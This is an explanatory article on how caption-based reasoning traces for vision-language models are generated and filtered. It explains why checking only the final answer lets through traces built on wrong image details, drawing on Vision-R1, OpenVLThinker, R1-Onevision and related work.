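# Why checking only the final answer keeps reasoning traces built on wrong image details

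## Captions, text-only teachers and the answer check

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Since early 2025, many developers have taught VLMs to reason by training them on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its final answer. These traces often came from a text-only teacher, a language model that worked from a written description instead of the image. Developers usually kept a trace if its final answer matched the label, the known correct answer. This test, called the answer check, does not compare the trace with the image.

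Suppose an image shows a line running along a ruler from the 0 mark to the 4 cm mark. The question is how long the line is, and the label is 4 cm. A captioning model wrongly describes the line as running from 1 cm to 5 cm. The teacher receives the caption and the question, subtracts 1 from 5 and answers 4 cm. Because the answer matches the label, the developer keeps the trace and uses it with the original image to train a VLM, the student. The student's training example now pairs an image of a line that starts at 0 with the words "the line starts at 1 cm".

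If the captioner had misplaced only one end, putting the line between 1 cm and 4 cm, the teacher would have answered 3 and the developer would have discarded the trace. The answer check therefore removes some caption errors, but it lets through those that leave the answer unchanged, such as a shift of both ends by the same amount.

A captioner could plausibly misread a ruler. The FlagEval Team at BAAI (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, tested 18 VLMs on pictures of measuring instruments. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correct reading for 30.2% of the 1,272 real-world images, and for 21.9% of those with a linear scale such as a ruler, even though the graders accepted any value within an interval. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from an open model family that also supplied captioners for trace datasets, was correct on 11.4% of linear scales. Yet Gemini named the right unit 96.2% of the time.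 The typical error was in fine detail, such as confusing adjacent tick marks. A caption can therefore get the ruler and the centimetres right but the number wrong, and still read fluently. The benchmark asked directly for a reading, so it doesn't measure how often general-purpose captions contain such errors.

*OpenVLThinker* (Deng, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes a real trace that looks much like the constructed one. A VLM that the team had trained on caption-based traces measures a line with a wooden ruler. It puts the left end of the line at 1 cm and the right end a little short of 5 cm, and it answers 4. The paper labels the example "with correct answer". The reading may well be right, but confirming it requires looking at the picture, because a model could write the same sentences about a line from 0 to 4 cm and its answer would still match the label.

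### Why developers borrowed traces from a model that cannot see

Text-only models learned to write long, self-correcting traces before VLMs did. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model that anyone could download. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to a good result. For mathematics problems, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The researchers deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained. A first version, trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its responses grew longer during training and came to include checks and second attempts.

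Two terms in the later VLM work come from this kind of training. In a cold start, developers train the model to reproduce a set of worked examples before reinforcement learning, so that it begins that stage with a usable style of reasoning. Rejection sampling means generating several traces for a question and keeping only those that pass a test. Guo and colleagues used it to collect about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only correct responses. For some of these, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the response against the reference. In the caption-based VLM datasets, the test is commonly the answer check, which keeps a trace if and only if its final answer matches the label.

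Filtering rationales by their answers came from text-only self-training. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write rationales, kept those that ended in the correct answer and trained the model on them. They assumed that these rationales are better than ones that end in a wrong answer, and said one of the method's contributions was that nobody has to check whether new rationales are correct.

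Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, first tried to give a VLM R1's style of reasoning by running reinforcement learning directly on 10,000 mathematics problems with images. The model struggled to produce complex reasoning, and when long training did lengthen its traces, its scores hardly improved. The team attributed this partly to a shortage of good multimodal reasoning data. Most existing traces followed step-by-step templates designed by humans and had little of the questioning and self-correction found in R1's traces. R1 could generate such traces in bulk without human annotators, but it cannot take images as input.

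Huang and colleagues got round this by having a VLM describe each image in detail and giving R1 the description. They kept the traces whose final answer matched the label, cleaned them up with further rules, and paired the text with the images for a cold start. They call the conversion "modality bridging"; a plainer name is caption bridging. Deng and colleagues published a similar recipe that month, as did Yang, He and colleagues (2025) in *R1-Onevision*.

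These developers knew that a caption is a poor substitute for the image. Yang and colleagues write that a model reasoning from captions cannot "see" the image directly, and they show a problem that DeepSeek-R1 gets wrong because GPT-4o left something out of the caption. This is the easy case for someone filtering a dataset, since the wrong answer shows that the trace is faulty. Deng and colleagues concede that captioning loses information and weakens the training data. They used captions anyway because they wanted the supervised stage mainly to establish a structure of reasoning, and they expected most of the remaining improvement to come from reinforcement learning.

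That defence has some force. If a student picks up only the habit of setting out a problem, trying something and checking it, then a wrong tick mark in an example may cost little. It is an assumption about what the student learns, though, and the training objective does not build it in. Supervised training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x),

where θ stands for the student's weights, x is the image with its question, y is the trace with its answer, and the sum runs over the training examples. Minimising L makes every word of y more probable given x. The "1" in "starts at 1 cm" is as much a target as the word "subtract", and no term in the formula measures whether y is true of the image in x.

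### Wrong premises, and whether the reasoning uses them

A visual premise is a claim about the image that a trace states or relies on. The ruler trace states two, that the line starts at 1 cm and that it ends at 5 cm. A trace can also rely on a premise without stating it. If a teacher writes "the line ends at 4 cm, so it is 4 cm long", the trace assumes that the line starts at 0, and a list of its premises should include that assumption. The subtraction 5 − 1 = 4 is not a visual premise, because it holds whatever the image contains.

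In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) go through a trace sentence by sentence, labelling each step as perception if it refers to something in the image, or as reasoning if it uses only facts already inferred. They then check only the perception steps against the image, and mark a step as unfaithful if it introduces "hallucinated or incorrect visual details".

A wrong premise can be misread or invented, and the two kinds of error have roughly different origins. A misread premise is a wrong claim about something that is in the image, and the teacher has usually inherited it from the caption. Both ends of the ruler line are misread premises. An invented premise has no basis in the image at all. Suppose the caption mentions a ruler and a line but gives no positions. The teacher can't calculate the line's length by subtraction, so it may write that a printed label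 beside the line gives the length as 4 cm. If the image has no such label, the teacher has invented the premise to fill a gap. Captioners invent details too. The distinction is useful because a misread premise normally appears in the caption already, whereas one the teacher invented appears only in the trace.

In an intermediate case, the teacher might fill the same gap by assuming that the line starts at 0, as it does in the constructed image. The teacher had no grounds for this assumption, but it does not count as a wrong premise because it is true of the image.

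A false-positive trace passes the answer check because its final answer is right, but it contains at least one wrong visual premise. The definition covers wrong premises that the reasoning uses and ones that the trace merely mentions. For example, if the ruler in the constructed case were plastic and the teacher, following the caption, called it wooden, the trace would contain a wrong premise, even though the calculation of the line's length depends on the starting mark and not on the ruler's material.

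One way to tell whether the reasoning used a wrong premise is to replace it with the true one and redo the inference. Changing "wooden" to "plastic" leaves the answer at 4. Changing the starting mark from 1 to 0 makes the subtraction give 5, so the reasoning used that premise. The premises have to be replaced one at a time, because correcting both ends of the line together returns the answer to 4, which would make both premises look unused even though the whole calculation depends on them.

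R1-style traces often assert something, write "wait" and revise it. A wrong premise can therefore appear early in a trace and be dropped before the calculation, which then doesn't use it. However, a text-only teacher has only the caption to go back to. When it rechecks its work, it can catch an arithmetic slip or a contradiction within the caption, but it can't discover that the line starts at 0.

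When counting false-positive traces, it helps to separate image errors that the reasoning uses, such as misread tick marks on a ruler, from those it never uses, such as calling the ruler wooden. A single figure that combines them is hard to interpret. Unused errors can still be harmful because the student model trains on a sentence that contradicts the image, which matters if the aim is a model that describes images accurately.

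### Three questions about a trace

Arguments about flawed traces often run together three questions:

- Is the final answer right?
- Are the premises in the trace true of the image?
- Did the model's answer in fact depend on the steps that it wrote down?

The word "faithful" makes the confusion worse because researchers use it to mean both that the premises are true and that the answer depends on the steps. Uppaal and colleagues use it in both senses in one sentence, although they measure only truth to the image.

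A model can misdescribe an image and still answer correctly, or describe it accurately and then reason its way to a wrong answer. Uppaal and colleagues print examples of both from ThinkLite-VL, a VLM with about 7 billion parameters. On MMVP, a benchmark of visual perception, a model acting as judge found 8.4% of ThinkLite-VL's perception sentences unfaithful, while only 35.0% of its answers were right. The researchers then had a second model flag bad perception steps so that ThinkLite-VL could rewrite them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the second model, the unfaithful share fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the unfaithful share fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%. Changes of a few points on one benchmark are weak evidence for a tendency in either direction, and the judge can make mistakes, but these results are a good reason not to use accuracy as a stand-in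 for faithfulness, or the reverse.

It is harder to find out whether the answer depended on the steps. A VLM may go straight from its internal representation of the image to an answer and write the steps as a justification that played no part. The natural test is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which VLMs finetuned with reinforcement learning received an image with a false caption. In most of the correct responses, the model ignored the caption and reasoned from the image. In other cases, it fully accepted the caption and described the scene accordingly. This shows that these models rely unevenly on text they are given. It is weaker evidence about whether they rely on their own written steps, which the experiment did not alter.

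In the ruler case the answer is right and both premises are false. The teacher's answer almost certainly depended on the stated steps, since the caption was its only source of information about the line. So the trace may be an accurate record of how the teacher got to 4, and it would pass a test for dependence. The student, however, has the image. After training it might get the 4 cm length from the image and still write "from 1 cm to 5 cm", in which case its answer would not depend on the stated steps.

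For someone who builds or judges a dataset, the main question is whether the premises in each trace are true of the image. The answer check doesn't settle this, and the student will learn to write those premises. Dataset builders can check them before training a student and without access to the teacher's internal workings, because they need only the trace, the image and a reliable way to compare them.

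## How caption-based traces are generated and filtered, step by step

Anyone building a caption-based dataset has to decide which model describes the image, whether that model is given the question or the answer, how many traces the teacher generates, how to compare answers with labels, and which correct trace to keep. Vision-R1 and OpenVLThinker describe these decisions in enough detail to follow each one, and they differ on most of them.

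### Vision-R1: a description written for the question

Huang and colleagues took their images and questions from two datasets, LLaVA-CoT with 100,000 items and Mulberry with 260,000. They captioned the images with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open VLM, and called a VLM twice for each item.

In the first call, the VLM receives the image, the question and the correct answer. It then describes the image and reasons in orderly steps to the answer, in a passage the team calls a "Pseudo-CoT" (pseudo chain of thought). The team used this passage to identify which details of the image matter, and did not train on it.

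In the second call, the VLM receives the image, the question and the Pseudo-CoT. It is prompted to write a description with "all the necessary details of the image to answer the question correctly". The prompt does not include the answer, but the Pseudo-CoT came from a model that had the answer, so the answer can leak into the description and from there into the trace.

DeepSeek-R1 then reasons from the description. After the answer check, rules remove logically inconsistent samples and replace some words to make the text coherent, though the paper doesn't list these rules. The remaining traces, each with its image, make up a dataset of 200,000 examples.

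A bar chart of infant mortality in Kiribati shows why the team used two calls. In a plain description, the captioner included the detail that each bar had its rate printed above it, but left out the rates. After going back and forth, DeepSeek-R1 gave a tentative answer of 34.2, based on supposed real statistics, and marked the figure as unconfirmed. This is an invented premise, as defined in the previous section. With the Pseudo-CoT, the captioner listed the rates and singled out the 2019 bar's value of 40.1, and R1 gave 40.1, the correct answer. The second description is clearly better, but it left R1 with almost nothing to work out.

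When Huang and colleagues assessed the quality of the finished dataset, they counted words that signal reflection. "Wait" occurs 585,719 times in the 200,000 traces, about three times per trace, compared with 2,300 times in LLaVA-CoT's 100,000. These counts confirm that the traces have R1's reflective style, but they don't measure whether the traces describe their images correctly.

They also trained student models on the data, with mixed results. Llama-3.2-11B-V improved from 48.6 to 62.7 on MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with images, and from 40.3 to 49.5 on a benchmark of hallucination and visual illusion. Both scores were higher than those of models trained on the LLaVA-CoT and Mulberry traces. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started out stronger, but its average over three math benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 44.5 after the cold start, then rose to 55.4 after reinforcement learning. The team blames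 the drop on overlong reasoning with many incorrect steps, but does not separate errors about the image from errors of inference.

### OpenVLThinker: a general caption and four attempts

For the first version of OpenVLThinker, Deng and colleagues collected about 59,200 items from six datasets of charts, geometry problems, tables, science diagrams and photographs. They captioned the images with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model from the same family. They prompted it for a detailed description that would help another AI model understand the image, without including the question or the answer.

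The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, a smaller text-only model trained on R1's outputs. It wrote four traces from the caption and the question. The team compared each final answer with the label, using exact match and a grading function from MathRuler, a software package for checking mathematical answers. They kept the shortest trace that passed.

They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on several versions of the data and tested it on MathVista:

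| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 68.5 |
| Unfiltered traces | 48.4 |
| Only traces under 500 words | 55.0 |
| Traces with reflections cut | 62.5 |

Deng and colleagues do not define "unfiltered". They write that the student trains on examples from the answer-verification procedure, and they introduce the length limit and the cutting of reflections to fix problems they found in those examples. "Unfiltered" therefore most likely means that the traces had passed the answer check but had not been filtered further. If so, the student lost 20 points by training on traces that all ended in the right answer.

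Deng and colleagues attribute the loss to verbosity. The raw traces were long and repetitive, probably because captioning had lost information, and the student became even more repetitive. In one example, the student keeps restating the same few sentences about whether the upper signs at a road junction show routes and the lower ones destinations, without making progress.

That explanation fits the table, since both ways of shortening the traces helped. But the table does not isolate the effect of wrong premises. All three training sets came from the same captioner and teacher, and nobody counted the wrong premises in any of them. The length limit may have removed many traces that ran long because the caption was poor, which would have reduced wrong premises as well as verbosity. Separating the two effects would require two training sets matched for length and style, both with only correct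 answers, where only one contained wrong premises.

In the cut that worked best, Deng and colleagues split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "But wait", discarded what followed and kept the final answer. If a teacher misread its caption, wrote "wait", corrected itself and got the right answer, this cut would keep the misreading and the right answer but delete the correction. They don't report how often this happened.

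The table below shows what each component of the two recipes has access to.

| Component | Image | Question | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-R1, first VLM call | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vision-R1, second VLM call | Yes | Yes | Only through the Pseudo-CoT |
| Vision-R1, teacher | No | Yes | Only if the description gives it away |
| Vision-R1, answer check | No | No | Yes |
| OpenVLThinker, captioner | Yes | No | No |
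| OpenVLThinker, teacher | No | Yes | No |
| OpenVLThinker, answer check | No | No | Yes |

In both recipes, the only components that take the image as input run before the trace is generated, so no later step compares the trace with the image.

### What speaks for each choice

A small captioner needs little compute to describe tens of thousands of images. But Deng and colleagues' captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, was smaller than the 7B student they were training and worse at interpreting images. Its developers report a MathVista score of 62.3 for the 3B model and 68.2 for the 7B model. The student was therefore learning from descriptions that it might have improved on. In a side experiment with 100 questions about images containing text, Deng and colleagues found that a text-only teacher answered more accurately from GPT-4o's captions than from those of LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an older open model. This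 result favours using the best captioner the budget allows, although the experiment measured final answers and not the captions' accuracy.

A captioner that isn't given the question has no basis for choosing which details to include, so it may leave out a number that the teacher needs. Including the question in its prompt largely solves this. If the prompt also includes the answer, more traces should pass the answer check, but passing is then weaker evidence that the description was right.

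**The number of traces.** Sampling more traces per question makes it more likely that at least one reaches the right answer. On the same 100 questions, with captions from LLaVA-v1.6-34B, the teacher answered 33 correctly with one attempt and 44 correctly at least once in four attempts. All four attempts use the same caption, though, so more sampling can't correct a detail the caption gets wrong. Deng and colleagues also had the teacher list what was missing from the caption and the captioner write a new one. The score fell from 33 to 29 with one attempt and rose from 44 to 46 with four, but with only 100 questions, these differences are hard to tell from no change.

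Checking the final answer by exact match takes little compute and is predictable, but it rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. A grading function such as MathRuler can help with mathematical notation. Open-ended answers usually need a language model as judge, which can accept different wording but can also make mistakes. *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used a GPT-based verifier for VLAA-Thinking, a dataset that includes open-ended questions.

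Keeping the shortest correct trace helps limit the verbosity that worried Deng and colleagues. A shorter trace often contains fewer claims about the image, and so has fewer chances of including a false one. But a trace can also be short because it leaves out an assumption that a longer one would have stated, so length is at best a rough guide to whether the premises are true.

### Checks that read the steps

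Some developers checked more than the final answer by having a model review the reasoning. Yang and colleagues did this for R1-Onevision, a dataset of about 155,000 examples, after putting unusual effort into the image descriptions. They used GPT-4o together with Grounding DINO, which locates objects and draws boxes around them, and EasyOCR, which extracts printed text and its position. The format of each description depended on the image. For example, a table became structured data, and a circuit diagram became code in a circuit-description language. These formats leave less room for vague wording and make the captioner commit to specific values, but those values can still be wrong.

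DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces from these descriptions. It was prompted to treat the caption as an image, to "act as if you can see it" and to avoid phrases such as "based on the caption". A model then rewrote any remaining references to a description, changing "based on the description" to "the image shows". This makes sense for a student model that will have the image and no caption, but it makes the dataset harder to audit because claims the teacher took from a caption now read like direct observations.

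Yang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to remove inaccurate, irrelevant or inconsistent steps. The prompt for judging a response requires that:

- the reasoning steps are correct;
- the final answer agrees with the standard answer;
- the reasoning proceeds from the image and not from a caption;
- every step is relevant.

As printed, the prompt supplies only the standard answer and the response. From these, a judge can catch bad arithmetic, a contradiction or a wrong conclusion, but it can't check whether a line in the image starts at 0 or 1. Without the image, the judge can apply the third requirement only to the response's wording, which the previous step has just changed, even though the requirement seems to be about visual premises.

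It is unclear how much training on the dataset helps student models. Yang and colleagues found that supervised training on it barely changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MathVerse, another mathematics benchmark with images (43.6 before, 43.4 after), and slightly raised its score on MathVision (25.4 to 26.3). On MathVista, Deng and colleagues measured 61.5 for the R1-Onevision model, well below the 68.5 they measured for the original Qwen model. Yang and colleagues reported 64.1 for R1-Onevision and 63.7 for the original. The two teams' scores for the original model differ by almost five points, so differences in test procedure probably explain part of the conflict.

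VLAA-Thinking's recipe is closer to OpenVLThinker's. GPT-4o describes the image, DeepSeek-R1 writes the trace, GPT-3.5-turbo removes mentions of the caption, and the verifier compares the trace's final answer with the label. Chen and colleagues did not check the premises, but they did two things that probably reduced how many were wrong.

They gave the teacher material from the source datasets as well as GPT-4o's caption. For CLEVR-Math, whose images are computer-generated scenes of simple objects, this included the instructions for synthesising the image, which can be more reliable than a caption. They also kept GeoQA170K, a dataset of geometry problems, out of the supervised training data because the captioner persistently hallucinated on it. So the team had noticed that captions could be wrong, but they dealt with this by excluding a whole dataset rather than testing individual traces.

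In their figures, the proportion of items that survive also varies by source. The pipeline kept 51,348 of 54,399 items (94%) from ArxivQA and 6,528 of 20,523 (32%) from VizWiz. The losses include items removed by the answer check and items removed by a filter on how much the rewriting had changed the text. A high survival rate could mean that the captions were good, or that the questions were easy to answer correctly from a poor caption.

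Training on VLAA-Thinking hurt the student models badly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on six reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.8 to 21.6 with 25,000 examples and to 12.7 with 126,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the student imitating the surface of expert reasoning. Repeated self-correction can't fully explain the drop, because they had already excluded traces containing it from the larger set. Wrong premises might have contributed, but we can't tell from this experiment, and more than a third of the 126,000 examples came from LLaVA-CoT rather than R1.

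Qwen2.5-VL's developers came closer to checking visual premises when they built the model's training data. They had an intermediate version of the model answer questions with known answers and kept the responses that matched, except those that switched languages, ran too long or repeated themselves. Although this model saw the image, the developers still warned that intermediate steps may ignore or misinterpret visual cues, so they added "rule-based and model-driven filtering strategies" to validate those steps.

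The team discloses almost nothing else about those filters. They don't give the rules, identify the checking model, say whether it receives the image, or report how many responses it rejected. They say that getting the steps to fit the image remains a challenge. Other developers can infer that answer matching did not satisfy the team, but they can't copy the filters or judge how well the filters work.

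### Teachers that see the image

Deng and colleagues used caption-based traces only in the first round of training. For the second round, their model, now trained with reinforcement learning, wrote the traces directly from the images, which they considered more reliable than converting images to text. Supervised training on 5,000 of these traces gave a score of 66.1 on MathVista, compared with 62.5 for the 25,000 caption-based ones. The new set was smaller and came from a different model, so image access alone may not explain the gain.

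By late 2025, capable open VLMs had reduced the need to generate traces from captions. *OpenMMReasoner* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with about 103,000 questions from public datasets, including OpenVLThinker's. Its teacher was Qwen3-VL-235B, a VLM that can work directly from the image. Each trace had to follow a set format, and its final answer had to pass a rule-based validator and a language model judge. With eight verified traces per question, the dataset had about 583,000 traces. Mathematics data from two other sources brought the total to 874,000.

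Their decision about which correct traces to keep is the opposite of Deng and colleagues'. Going from one verified trace per question to eight raised the student's average over three mathematics benchmarks from 50.5 to 55.2. They then tried two further filters:

| Filter on the eight-trace data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2 |
| Removing extremely short traces | 54.2 |
| Filtering by question difficulty | 51.3 |

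Zhang and colleagues attributed the losses to reduced diversity and left both filters out. This is a reasonable warning against discarding data without a good reason, but it isn't evidence against checking premises, because neither filter selects traces for being true of the image. A filter that did might be worth using even if it reduced diversity somewhat.

The student model was again Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its average before training was 45.3, so training on supervised traces improved it, whereas the student models of Deng and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues had got worse. Image access may not explain the difference, because the teacher was also much stronger, the dataset far larger and the training settings different. A fair test would give the same teacher the image for half the questions and a caption for the other half.

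Giving the teacher the image directly removes captioning errors as a source of misread premises. The teacher can still misread the image, as VLMs often do with measuring instruments, and all eight traces for a question may repeat the same misreading. Zhang and colleagues say their data underwent "rigorous step-by-step validation", but the method they describe checks only the format and the final answer. The judge prompt they print, which they used for evaluating models, contains the question, the label and the model's answer, but no image.

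One of the traces printed to demonstrate quality shows what such checks can leave unverified. The diagonals of a parallelogram meet at O and divide it into four triangles of area 3, and the question asks for the combined area of triangles AOE and BOF. The teacher's trace reaches 3, the answer in the dataset, by treating triangle EOD as congruent to AOE, and FOC as congruent to BOF. If E lies on side AD, as the names of the triangles suggest, AOE and EOD can be congruent only if the diagonals are equally long, which makes the parallelogram a rectangle. Yet the combined area is 3 in any parallelogram, as long as E, O and F lie on one line. The right answer therefore doesn't show whether the triangles are congruent, and checking that would require looking at the figure.

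## How a wrong image detail can still lead to the right answer

The combined area of triangles AOE and BOF is 3 in a rectangle and in any other parallelogram, so an answer of 3 doesn't show whether the teacher pictured the right figure. Many questions have this property, and we can use some notation to show how much it weakens the answer check.

Let q be the question and z the facts in the image that bear on it. Let z′ be the visual premises in the trace, and let f(q, z) be the answer that follows by sound reasoning from the question and a set of facts. If the label is correct, it equals f(q, z). A teacher that reasons soundly from its premises answers f(q, z′), so the answer check keeps the trace whenever

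f(q, z′) = f(q, z).

A dataset builder wants the image details in the trace to match the image (z′ = z), which is a stronger condition than a correct final answer. Sound reasoning from correct details always gives the right answer, but getting that answer proves the details correct only if every other set of details would have led to a different one.

In the ruler case, suppose that the ruler has marks from 0 to 10 and that the line runs between two of them. The line then has 55 possible positions. The number that pass the check depends on the question:

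| Question | Correct answer | Positions that give this answer | False positions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the line start and end? | 0 cm and 4 cm | 1 | 0 |
| How long is the line? | 4 cm | 7 | 6 |
| Is the line longer than 3 cm? | Yes | 28 | 27 |

All three rows use the same image and the same answer check. Changing only the wording of the question can turn a strict test of the caption into one that about half of all possible captions would pass.

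All this assumes that the teacher reasons correctly. If it makes mistakes, its answer may not equal f(q, z′), and more false premises can pass the check. Suppose the caption wrongly puts the line between 1 cm and 4 cm. A teacher that counts the marks the line touches (1, 2, 3 and 4) instead of the gaps between them gets 4. This matches the correct answer, so the check keeps a trace with a false premise and a faulty method.

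### Routes that appear in published traces

Researchers have published some traces in which a model misdescribes an image and still answers correctly. These models had access to the image, so the examples show how a wrong premise can remain in a trace that reaches the right answer, but not how often this happens with a text-only teacher.

The simplest case is a wrong detail that the reasoning never uses. Deng and colleagues show an output that OpenVLThinker produced early in reinforcement learning, for a problem about a parallelogram cut along a dashed line to make a rectangle. The task is to find the rectangle's longer side. The output gives the parallelogram's top base as 21 cm and its bottom base as 17 cm, and its final answer is 21 cm, which matches the label. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equal, so we know without looking at the image that at least one of these readings is wrong.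 The wrong one is probably the 17 cm, which isn't used to reach the answer.

A wrong detail can also leave the answer unchanged even when the reasoning uses it. If a chart has bars at 40 and 25, a caption that puts the taller one at 45 still leads to the right answer about which is taller. Rounding can have the same effect, since a true length of 4.2 cm and a misreading of 3.8 cm both round to 4 cm. So can answer options. If the options are 20, 40, 60 and 80, a teacher that calculates 43 will probably choose 40.

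In another of Deng and colleagues' outputs, the question is whether the line called Forest Green has the highest peak in a chart of seven lines. The model describes all seven and correctly answers no, because the red line goes higher. Comparing those two lines is enough to answer the question, so the correct answer is no evidence that the model described the other five accurately.

In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) tested VLMs on picture puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests and annotated the reasoning of the best model, Claude Sonnet-3.5, by hand. They found perception errors in 29% of its correct answers, and they show similar cases from GPT-4o. In one puzzle, five boxes contain arrows pointing up, down, right, left and up. GPT-4o read the fourth arrow as pointing down. It predicted that the next box would have a down arrow and six dots, and it chose option A, which was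 correct. It said the arrows alternate between up and down, which doesn't fit even its own reading of the third arrow as pointing right. Because there were only five options, GPT-4o could choose the right one with a partly wrong account of the pattern.

Sometimes the question's wording or general knowledge is enough to answer it. Suppose a diagram shows a food web, and the question asks which of grass, rabbit and fox is a producer. A teacher can answer "grass" from school biology even if the caption has reversed every arrow in the diagram. If the trace repeats the reversed arrows, it becomes a false-positive trace. Mathematics questions often state in words what the figure shows, so a trace can likewise repeat a caption's error and still reach the right answer. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and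 colleagues (2026) cite earlier benchmarks, including MathVerse, as evidence that VLMs often exploit such redundant text instead of relying on the image. A text-only teacher seems at least as likely to do so, because it cannot see the image.

Even when the reasoning fails, a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues give an example from InternVL3-38B, an open VLM, which had to find angle B of a pentagon inscribed in a circle. The model treated three of the pentagon's angles as equal, calculated 130° for each and wrote that angle B was 130°. The options were 50°, 75°, 80° and 100°, and it chose 100°, which was correct. A check that compares only the chosen letter with the label would keep this trace, even though the trace gives angle B as 130° and the label gives it as 100°.

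A model can also pick the right option for a reason that has nothing to do with the puzzle. Claude Sonnet-3.5 correctly assigned a figure to Set B because, it said, the black squares in Set B are always together at the bottom. Kanade and Ganu classify this description as a hallucination. The actual rule was that in Set B there are as many crossed boxes as circles and as many shaded boxes as stars. The model had only three options, so it could easily have been right by luck.

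### Routes inferred from how developers make the data

The evidence for the remaining routes is less direct. They follow from the design of the pipelines, and for some, researchers have documented only one part.

Two errors can cancel, as they do when a captioner shifts both ends of the ruler line. Errors with a common cause can cancel systematically. If a captioner misjudges where a chart's axis begins and reads every bar 10 units too high, every difference between bars is still correct. If it reads hundreds as thousands, every ratio is still correct. Bars of 200 and 500 become 2,000 and 5,000, but the second is still 2.5 times the first. Swapping the values of two bars leaves their total unchanged. Questions about differences, ratios and totals are common in chart datasets, and each type can be answered correctly despite a different kind of misreading.

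A captioner that has seen the answer can write a description to fit it, and Vision-R1's two-call recipe allows this. Suppose a chart has bars at 18 and 30, and the question asks for the difference, 12. A captioner that can't read the bars precisely might put them at 20 and 30. The teacher would then answer 10, and the check would reject the trace. But if the captioner knows the answer is 12, it might put the bars at 20 and 32. Both numbers are now wrong, but their difference is 12, so the trace passes. In the notation above, the captioner is choosing z′ from the premises that yield the label.

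Huang and colleagues don't report a case like this, and knowing the answer could just as well help a captioner read the chart correctly, for example by prompting a second look at a blurred digit. But giving the captioner the answer makes the answer check much harder to interpret, because the check relies on wrong descriptions tending to produce wrong answers, and leakage weakens that connection.

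A description can also contain the answer, as Vision-R1's detailed description of the Kiribati chart does. A teacher can then copy the answer even if the rest of the description is wrong. Models tend to follow answers they find in their input. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues took MathVerse questions that appeared entirely in the image, selected those that a model usually answered correctly, and added a text hint that pointed to a wrong option. Most types of hint made the model more likely to choose that option. In one trace, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked out a length of 2√3, confirmed it by a second method and then answered 6, because the prompt attributed that answer to a Stanford professor. An answer check would have caught these errors because the hints were false, but it would pass a teacher that copied a correct answer from the description.

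A text-only teacher may fill a gap in the caption with whatever makes the problem solvable. Huang and colleagues document a case in which DeepSeek-R1 invented a figure of 34.2 for the Kiribati chart, where the true value was 40.1. A check of the final answer would have rejected that answer. But if the question had been whether the 2019 rate was below 45, the invented figure would have led to the right answer.

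If the answer depends on a single missing number, and each value of that number gives a different answer, a teacher that reasons soundly can only get the right answer by supplying the right number. But when several details are missing, wrong ones can still lead to the right answer. Suppose a triangle has angles marked 100° and 35°, the question asks for the third angle, and the options are 25°, 45°, 65° and 85°. If the caption mentions neither mark, a teacher may notice 45° among the options, assume a right-angled triangle with two equal sides, and correctly answer 45°, even though the triangle in the image has no right angle.

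### Models that settle on an answer early

A VLM can also get the right answer directly from the image and then misdescribe the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues looked for this pattern in 18 VLMs, using multiple-choice questions from MathVerse, the science benchmark ScienceQA and the physics benchmark PhyX. They cut each trace off after every step and had the model answer from the image, the question and the steps so far. They recorded the probability of each option to find the step after which the model's preferred option stopped changing.

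Many models favoured their final answer before writing anything or within the first few steps. The main experiments limited traces to five steps, so the researchers also tested four 8-billion-parameter models without a limit. The table shows the step at which these models settled on their final answer, for cases where that answer was correct. Step 0 is before any written reasoning.

| Model | Mean step | Median step |
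|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 1.30 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 4.78 | 6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, standard mode | 0.94 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, thinking mode | 2.00 | 0 |

A median of 0 means that, in at least half of its correct answers, the model's top choice was already the final option before it wrote any reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking is an exception. On the version of MathVerse with the most text, it answered 307 of 436 questions correctly, and its initial choice had been wrong in 185 of those 307. For the Instruct version, the initial choice had been wrong in 96 of 338 correct answers. So training a model to reason can make the written steps matter more, at least in the Qwen family.

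A model that settles on an answer early might still have changed its answer if the reasoning steps had pointed elsewhere. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) gives reason to think this is possible. It finds that when open VLMs produce their final answer, the answer can follow misleading text in the trace even though the image still supports a different one. The paper's proposed repair leaves the trace unchanged and shifts the model's attention from answer-related text to selected parts of the image.

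The answer check discards a trace if the VLM follows a false description to a wrong answer, but keeps the trace, false description included, if the model had already settled on the right answer from the image. The second case can occur with teachers that see the image, such as the one behind OpenMMReasoner, and with students that generate their own training data. A text-only teacher may also settle early, but only from the question, the caption or general knowledge. All the experiments used multiple-choice questions, where a model can favor one option from the start. Settling early is presumably harder when the model has to calculate a number.

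### From routes to a contamination rate

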